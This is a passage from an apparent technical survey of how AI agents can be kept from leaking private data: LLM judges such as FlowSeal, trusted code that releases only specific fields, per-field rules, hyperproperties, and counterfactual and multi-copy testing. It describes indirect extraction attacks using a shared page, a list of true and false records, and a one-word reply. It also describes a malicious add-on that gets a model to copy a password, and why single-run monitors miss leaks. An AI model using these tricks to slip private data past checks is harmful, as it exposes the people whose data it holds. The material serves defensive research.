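An owner's decision can often reflect the norms better than a label does, but only if the agent asks and the owner answers. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built a system called FlowSeal that sends the owner a request naming the records, recipient, purpose and channel. In its default test setting, owners ignored every request. In another test, owners were told to consent when asked, and sharing was the right outcome. Agents with FlowSeal still shared only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under four other defences. Shim and colleagues attribute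 this to FlowSeal's agents asking for consent less often.

### A language model as judge

Shim and colleagues show that letting a language model judge each release can fail badly when the model is also the agent talking to the other person. The reason to use a model at all is that nobody can write down every norm in advance.

In their main example, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants it. An earlier defence instructs the agent to check who is asking, request Mark's consent and wait for his answer. Emily can get around these instructions with requests that don't look like requests for information:

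- She creates a shared page with a blank section for Jane's professional notes, and the agent fills in what it knows about Mark.
- She lists true and false records about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The ones left are true.
- She asks by email for a one-word reply, "completed", while a shared page tells the agent to write down the details there.

The second attack works through an implicit flow, because the agent never writes anything private. Across 105 scenarios, the three attacks extracted 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items. Even when the agent was told to reason about contextual integrity before each action, the attack using the shared page extracted 89.9%.

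FlowSeal moves the final check out of the conversation:

1. Ordinary code records which protected items the agent has read.
2. When the agent tries to write to someone who isn't already approved, the code intercepts the call.
3. A separate model receives the protected items and the proposed text. It answers only "safe" or "blocked".
4. If the text is blocked, the agent can rewrite it or ask the owner for consent.

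With FlowSeal, the attacks extracted 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%, and agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best of the other defences completed 75.9% but leaked far more. When Shim and colleagues replaced the judge with code that always returned "blocked", agents completed no harmless tasks. When the code always returned "safe", they completed 79.4%, but the shared-page attack extracted 24.9%. So the judge helped to distinguish harmless messages from leaks.

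The judge checks only whether the text reveals anything from the protected items, and the owner must approve any text that does. The judge isn't told who the recipient is or what the disclosure is for, so it can't assess whether the disclosure fits the setting. If Mark's doctor asked for the diagnosis in an emergency, the judge would block the disclosure, just as it does for Emily.

The judge also makes mistakes, most often by missing paraphrases. Shim and colleagues prove that private data can reach an unapproved recipient only if the judge wrongly answers "safe". An attacker might also spread one fact over several messages that each look harmless. The tests didn't include prompt injection, which could place text aimed at the judge in the message it examines.

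Shim and colleagues contrast FlowSeal with FIDES, which they say leaves all enforcement to its language model. Kolluri and colleagues, who built on the FIDES code, give a different account. They say the model chooses which variables to open, but ordinary code checks the labels and decides whether a call needs approval.

### Trusted code and rules for each field

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, gives the decision to code and lets the model only make proposals. Suppose a coding agent reads an untrusted error log that names a faulty file:

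1. The model proposes the file's path.
2. Trusted code converts the path to a standard form and checks it against the project.
3. If the path passes, the code issues a typed release, which lets this value fill one particular field of a tool call.
4. A final check confirms that the agent has authority for every protected field, for the exact effect of the call and for making the call at all.

The release doesn't let the path fill any other field, so the log can affect which file is named but not whether a change is marked as approved. The agent may still quote the log in a comment, where the quoted text has no authority.

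In 400 coding tasks, the system let no unauthorized action through, and the agents completed 231 safely. The other 169 failed, 73 because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the proposed change got no authorization, and 35 because the authorized change didn't solve the task. The checks were necessary, since in one adversarial test the models proposed an unauthorized value in 196 of 300 cases.

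These typed releases let untrusted values influence actions but don't release secrets, so the results can't be compared directly with FlowSeal's leak rates. The same design could also work for confidentiality. Like Alice's module in Laminar, a program could release one of Ruth's free hours and make it valid only in a reply to Karl. A persuasive email couldn't make this program release her appointments, but the program could answer only questions that its author had foreseen.

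Writing such checks takes a lot of work. Santos-Grueiro's policies cover 24 types of action with 149 fields, and an initial review found 18 problems, including releases that weren't limited to a destination and approvals written as free text.

A simpler approach is to write one rule per field. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a commercial system that passes some fields of each tool call unchanged, passes others in a less revealing form, and blocks the rest, including any field that nobody has classified. For an email, the system passes the number of attachments and the domain of the recipient's address, but not the subject. For a payment, it replaces the payee's name with a yes or no for whether the payee is on an approved list.

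Of the 19 fields in Oswal's own set of policies, 11 pass unchanged, six pass in reduced form and two don't pass. The rules control only what reaches the software that authorizes actions and its permanent log, but rules for what the email's recipient sees could take the same form.

Even such simple rules can go wrong. One was meant to remove identifiers from file paths by looking for parts that were all digits or had another familiar format. It left `patient-record-778812` intact because the number was attached to words. Oswal fixed this by dropping the last part of every path. This is safer than trying to recognize every kind of identifier, but it prevents rules about particular files or file types.

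Rules for each field also can't account for context. Oswal acknowledges that the system can't treat a field as sensitive only when the recipient is outside the company. The system would therefore handle Ruth's sick leave the same way in a message about payroll and in one about football.

A language model might detect that difference, and it can help without being able to release anything. In Zhang's system, an optional model can flag a request for human review, but its findings can't replace a missing permission. If it misses a problem, the other checks still apply, and if it raises a false alarm, a human has to review one more message. FlowSeal's judge has more power, because a "safe" verdict from it is enough to send a message to someone the owner never approved.

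## Can anyone check that only the authorized part got out?

Suppose Ruth lets her assistant tell Karl which mornings she is free next week, but not why she is busy on the others. She has an appointment on Monday and is free on Tuesday and Wednesday. The assistant offers Karl Tuesday.

Suppose Monday's appointment is a budget meeting, and the assistant writes "Tuesday works". If the appointment had been surgery, it would have written "Wednesday works" to give Ruth a day to recover. She is free on the same mornings either way, so the choice of day depends on something she never agreed to reveal. Either message looks harmless on its own, because the violation is the difference between the two runs and only one of them happens.

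### Why one run can't settle it

Some rules apply to each run of a system separately, such as a rule against writing to the network after reading a file. Anyone with a full record of a run can tell whether it broke that rule. Other rules apply to the whole set of runs that a system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider named these hyperproperties in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A limit on the average response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. Noninterference is also a hyperproperty, with or without a release function $D$.

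Clarkson and Schneider show that a system can violate a policy even when each of its runs is acceptable on its own. The policy in their example requires that a system's possible outputs not depend on a secret bit. A system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three, satisfies the policy because its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit violates it, even though the first system could have produced any of the same runs.

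Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply this to AI agents. Their main example is also a scheduling assistant that may share free and busy times but not the reasons. They prove that a check on single runs that never raises a false alarm detects no violation of noninterference relative to $D$. The proof is short:

1. Take any run, and imagine an agent that can produce only that run. No two of its runs differ, so the agent satisfies the policy.
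2. A check that flagged the run would raise a false alarm about this agent. A check without false alarms therefore can't flag it.
3. The same holds for every run, so the check never flags anything, including the runs of agents that do violate the policy.

An agent with only one possible run is artificial, but in Ruth's case an assistant that offers Tuesday whenever Tuesday is free would serve equally well as an example. The result covers every check that examines a single run, however intelligent the check is and even if it has access to the whole calendar. This includes a person reading each email before it goes out.

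Never raising a false alarm is a demanding condition, though. A sensible guard would block an email in which the assistant wrote "Not Monday, Ruth is having surgery", even though some strange agent might write that sentence whatever the calendar contained. The theorem matters more when the assistant chooses between, say, Tuesday and Wednesday, because the message itself gives no reason for suspicion.

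For agents that choose partly at random, the requirement is that the reason must not change the probability of any choice. Compare two assistants:

- One always flips a fair coin between Tuesday and Wednesday.
- The other flips a coin if Monday's appointment is a budget meeting, but always offers Tuesday if it is surgery.

Only the second assistant violates the requirement, but either could send "Tuesday works". A monitor that sees only this message must treat both assistants the same way, so it either raises a false alarm about the first or misses the second's violation. Pandey and colleagues construct such a pair for any message an agent might send.

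Their survey of six published designs for guarding agents, including CaMeL and FIDES, found none that compares runs. Showing a language model one step at a time doesn't help either. When a pair of runs violated the policy, eight of nine models never objected if they saw one step at a time, but eight of the nine caught the violation every time if they saw both runs together.

A designer who wants to detect these violations must therefore compare runs or accept false alarms. Monitors that rely only on labels raise false alarms.

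Inspecting the software in advance isn't enough. Li and colleagues describe an email add-on whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. The model composes that text by following written instructions, which tell it to use a fixed template in a harmless version and to copy in a password in a malicious one. The code is identical, so a reviewer who examines only the code must trust both versions or neither. A reviewer who reads the instructions might spot this attack, but would still have to predict what the model will do with them.

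### Changing only the forbidden fact

A tester can run the agent repeatedly with one private fact changed and everything else fixed. This is called counterfactual testing. Dong and colleagues used it to find out whether a customer's income affected a product offer when the model was not allowed to use it:

1. They wrote matched customer profiles with incomes of $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000. The task, the rules and everything else stayed the same.
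2. They ran each profile five times with two DeepSeek models and two levels of pressure to use the income, making 60 calls.
3. They compared calls with different incomes, and also repeated calls with the same income, to see how much the output varied anyway.

Outputs differed in 58 of the 60 matched pairs of calls with different incomes. This is not strong evidence of a leak, because outputs also differed in all 120 pairs with the same income, mostly in wording and in a field for the review status. The recommended product tier was "standard" in every call, and none of the statistical tests showed an effect of income (the smallest p-value was 0.118).

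Because a negative result means little if the test couldn't have detected a leak, Dong and colleagues ran 30 more calls in which the policy told the models to recommend a standard, premium or luxury product according to income. The models did so every time, so the tier carried 1.585 bits of information about income, the maximum for three equally likely incomes. This showed that the models could use the income and that the test could detect it when they did.

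But 60 calls can't rule out a small effect, because each income appeared in only 20 of them. Even if we treat those 20 as equivalent, a model that recommended a better product to the richest customers 10% of the time would have a 12% chance of never doing so in the test.

Pandey and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping the free and busy times fixed and changing only the hidden reason. They found no leak in 80 episodes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Their analysis initially indicated a leak because one word appeared more often in one condition than in the other, although the assistant had offered the same times in both. They dismissed this result because their policy covered the offered times, any stated reason, the level of detail and the recipient, but not wording. That is reasonable for most purposes, but under the strict requirement the wording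 must not depend on the reason either, since Karl can see the words.

Detecting small effects takes many runs. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves that detecting a difference of size $\varepsilon$ between two distributions takes on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}$$

runs for each version of the private data, even if the agent has only two possible replies. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the work. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday 50% of the time when Monday's appointment is a budget meeting. With common statistical settings (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), a tester needs about 390 runs per calendar to detect a rise to 60%, and about 39,000 to detect a rise to 51%.

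The test also takes more work as the number of possible replies grows, so comparing only the offered day takes much less work than comparing the full text of the email. Comparing only the day can miss a leak in the wording. But flagging any difference in the text doesn't work, because the false-alarm rate then equals the chance that two harmless runs differ. For a language model that words its replies at random, Xu notes, this chance is close to 100%, as in Dong and colleagues' 120 pairs.

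The runs cover only the facts the tester thought to change, no matter how many there are. If the tester replaces the budget meeting with a dental appointment, an assistant that makes allowances only for surgery will pass.

### Comparing runs while the agent works

A monitor could also make the comparison each time the assistant is about to send something. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) shows how a monitor can construct a run to compare with the one it observed, instead of waiting for the system to produce one. The monitor could replace "surgery" with "busy" in a copy of the calendar and run the assistant again without sending anything. The constructed run must be one the assistant could have produced, because otherwise a difference between the two runs may only reflect how the monitor built the second one.

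Suppose the assistant offers Wednesday with the real calendar and Tuesday with the altered one. If the monitor blocks the reply, Karl hears nothing when Ruth is having surgery but would have heard "Tuesday" if she had a budget meeting, so the block itself leaks the reason. The monitor can avoid this by always sending the reply from the altered calendar, which also removes the need to compare the two replies.

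Devriese and Piessens describe an earlier system, TightLip, that faced this choice. It ran a second copy of a program on a version of a private file with the secrets removed, and compared what the two copies did. When they diverged, TightLip could block the original program, stop it, or continue with the second copy, among other options. Comparing the two after that was no longer very informative, so TightLip had to treat all later output from the original program as sensitive.

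### One copy for each clearance level

Devriese and Piessens's own method, secure multi-execution, doesn't depend on detecting a leak, because the copy of the program that writes to outsiders never receives private data. Two rules coordinate the copies:

- If a more private copy needs a public input, it waits for the public copy to fetch it and then reuses the answer. This prevents the system from, for example, asking the user the same question twice.
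- The public copy never waits for a more private one, so private data can't affect when a public message goes out.

They prove that if the public copy always runs first, noninterference holds even when an observer can measure timing, which most definitions of noninterference ignore. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) explains that no method can detect violations of noninterference exactly, so methods that promise security without false alarms change what a program does instead. All the known ones run a program more than once, as this approach does.

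Running extra copies takes more time or memory. In tests of a web browser's JavaScript engine with two levels, running one copy after the other generally at least doubled the running time but used little extra memory. Running them side by side added 2% to 25% to the running time on most tests, and 50% to 100% to memory use. One test ran faster than normal because the two copies could wait for different inputs at the same time. An agent would usually need extra model calls for each copy, and it could need many copies if there are many possible sets of readers.

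Randomness causes another problem for agents. If Ruth's assistant ran as two copies, the public one might offer Karl Tuesday while the private one told Ruth that it had offered Wednesday. To avoid this, the private copy would have to read what the public one had sent. Devriese and Piessens see no fundamental obstacle to handling randomness, but their proofs cover only programs that make no random choices.

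The public copy also can't do a flow-requiring task if it receives a blank calendar. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Secure Multi-Execution* extends the method to allow declassification. The public copy could then be told which mornings Ruth is free or busy. If the assistant only has to answer Karl, the private copy is then unnecessary.

### Giving the agent only what it may reveal

The simplest design is therefore to have a small program compute $D$ before the agent starts and give the agent only the result. Pandey and colleagues also recommend generating a message from the authorized data alone, because this removes the forbidden influence without anyone having to detect it.

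For Karl's request, it works as follows:

1. Trusted code reads Ruth's calendar and marks each morning as free or busy.
2. The application starts a new conversation that contains Karl's email and this list. The assistant has no calendar tool.
3. The assistant chooses a morning and writes the reply.

Suppose the assistant tends to offer the earliest free morning, but leaves a day for recovery if it knows about surgery. The table shows what it does on three calendars.

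| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | What the code passes on | Reply with the full calendar | Reply with only the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget meeting | Free | Free | Busy, free, free | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Surgery | Free | Free | Busy, free, free | Wednesday | Tuesday |
| Surgery | Interview | Free | Busy, busy, free | Wednesday | Wednesday |

With only the list, the assistant can't distinguish the first two calendars, so its replies match. It can still reply differently for the third, where Ruth is busy on Tuesday, because she has agreed to reveal that.

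The general proof takes one line. Let $A$ be the agent's behaviour, $x$ the public input, $h$ the private data, and $r$ the agent's random choices, which don't depend on the calendar. Everything an outsider sees is then

$$\mathrm{Obs}(x,h) = A(x, D(h), r).$$

If $D(h) = D(h')$, the agent receives the same input in both cases, so the distribution of what Karl sees is the same. This is noninterference relative to $D$. The design therefore restores noninterference for everything outside $D$, including why Ruth is busy, however the model behaves. Even if the model is careless or Karl's email contains a prompt injection, the model can't leak the reason because it never received it.

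The equation holds only if private data has no other route to the agent. In practice, there are several routes to close:

- The agent's long-term memory may contain Ruth's appointments from an earlier task.
- Ruth may reveal the reason in her request, for example by typing "Offer Karl a morning, but not the day after my surgery".
- The trusted code may pass on too much, perhaps by including an appointment's title in an error message.
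- The code may take longer on a full calendar, which could delay the reply.

A reviewer can check these points without predicting what the model will write. The trusted code is also short enough for a formal proof. Clarkson and Schneider describe self-composition, which combines two copies of a program and renames the variables in one of them. For Ruth's code, a verifier would have to prove that if the two calendars have the same free mornings at the start of the combined program, the two lists are the same at the end. Standard methods can prove this because it only involves single runs of the combined program.

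Such proofs need care. *Assuming You Knew* (Naumann, 2026) revisits a 2018 theory that expresses release policies as facts on which two runs must agree. The original proof had a significant flaw, and Naumann checked the announced correction by computer and found that some of its details were also wrong.

Withholding data can make the agent less useful. In the second row of the table, the assistant books a meeting for the morning after surgery, which Ruth may not want. She can mark Tuesday as busy herself, or widen $D$ to include her preferred mornings. Either way, Karl may learn a little more, but Ruth makes that choice rather than the assistant.

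The trusted code can also pass on less by picking one of Ruth's free mornings at random and giving the assistant only that one. The assistant then only words the reply, and Karl can't learn about Ruth's other mornings by persuading it to list them.

### When nobody can write the release function in advance

Free and busy times are easy to compute because a calendar stores appointments in a fixed format. Suppose Ruth instead asks an agent to summarize her emails about Project X for her manager. She wants to release "the news about the project", but no short program can pick that out of a mailbox, and Ruth may not know what the news is until someone has read the emails. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that specifying $D$ for realistic work can take substantial human judgment.

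A language model could read the emails and extract the news, but the same problem would then apply to that model. It sees the whole mailbox, so anything there can influence what it includes. If $D(h)$ is defined as whatever the model passes on, an agent that sends exactly that satisfies the requirement even when the model passes on Ruth's medical news. The guarantee is meaningful only if somebody specifies $D$ independently of what the model does.

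Ruth can choose a broad $D$ that code can compute, such as all emails in the Project X folder. Nothing outside the folder can then influence the summary. But one of those emails may say "I'll be away after Monday's operation, so the launch slips a week", and the guarantee doesn't stop the summary from mentioning the operation, because the whole email is in $D$. Code could first delete known passwords and account numbers from the folder, but it can't reliably find every sentence about someone's health.

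For some email replies, Ruth can separate the decision from the writing. When a supplier offers a price in confidence, she can decide whether to accept it, and the assistant can write the reply using only her decision and the supplier's email. Her budget and the rival offers then affect the reply only through that decision. This works when the reply depends on a few facts she can name in advance. If the supplier asks what she thinks of a ten-page proposal, a useful answer may depend on far more than she could list.

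Ruth can also read the text before it goes out. She would notice the operation in the summary and could delete it. But she sees only one run, so she might not notice that the assistant left out a delay because of something it read in a private email.
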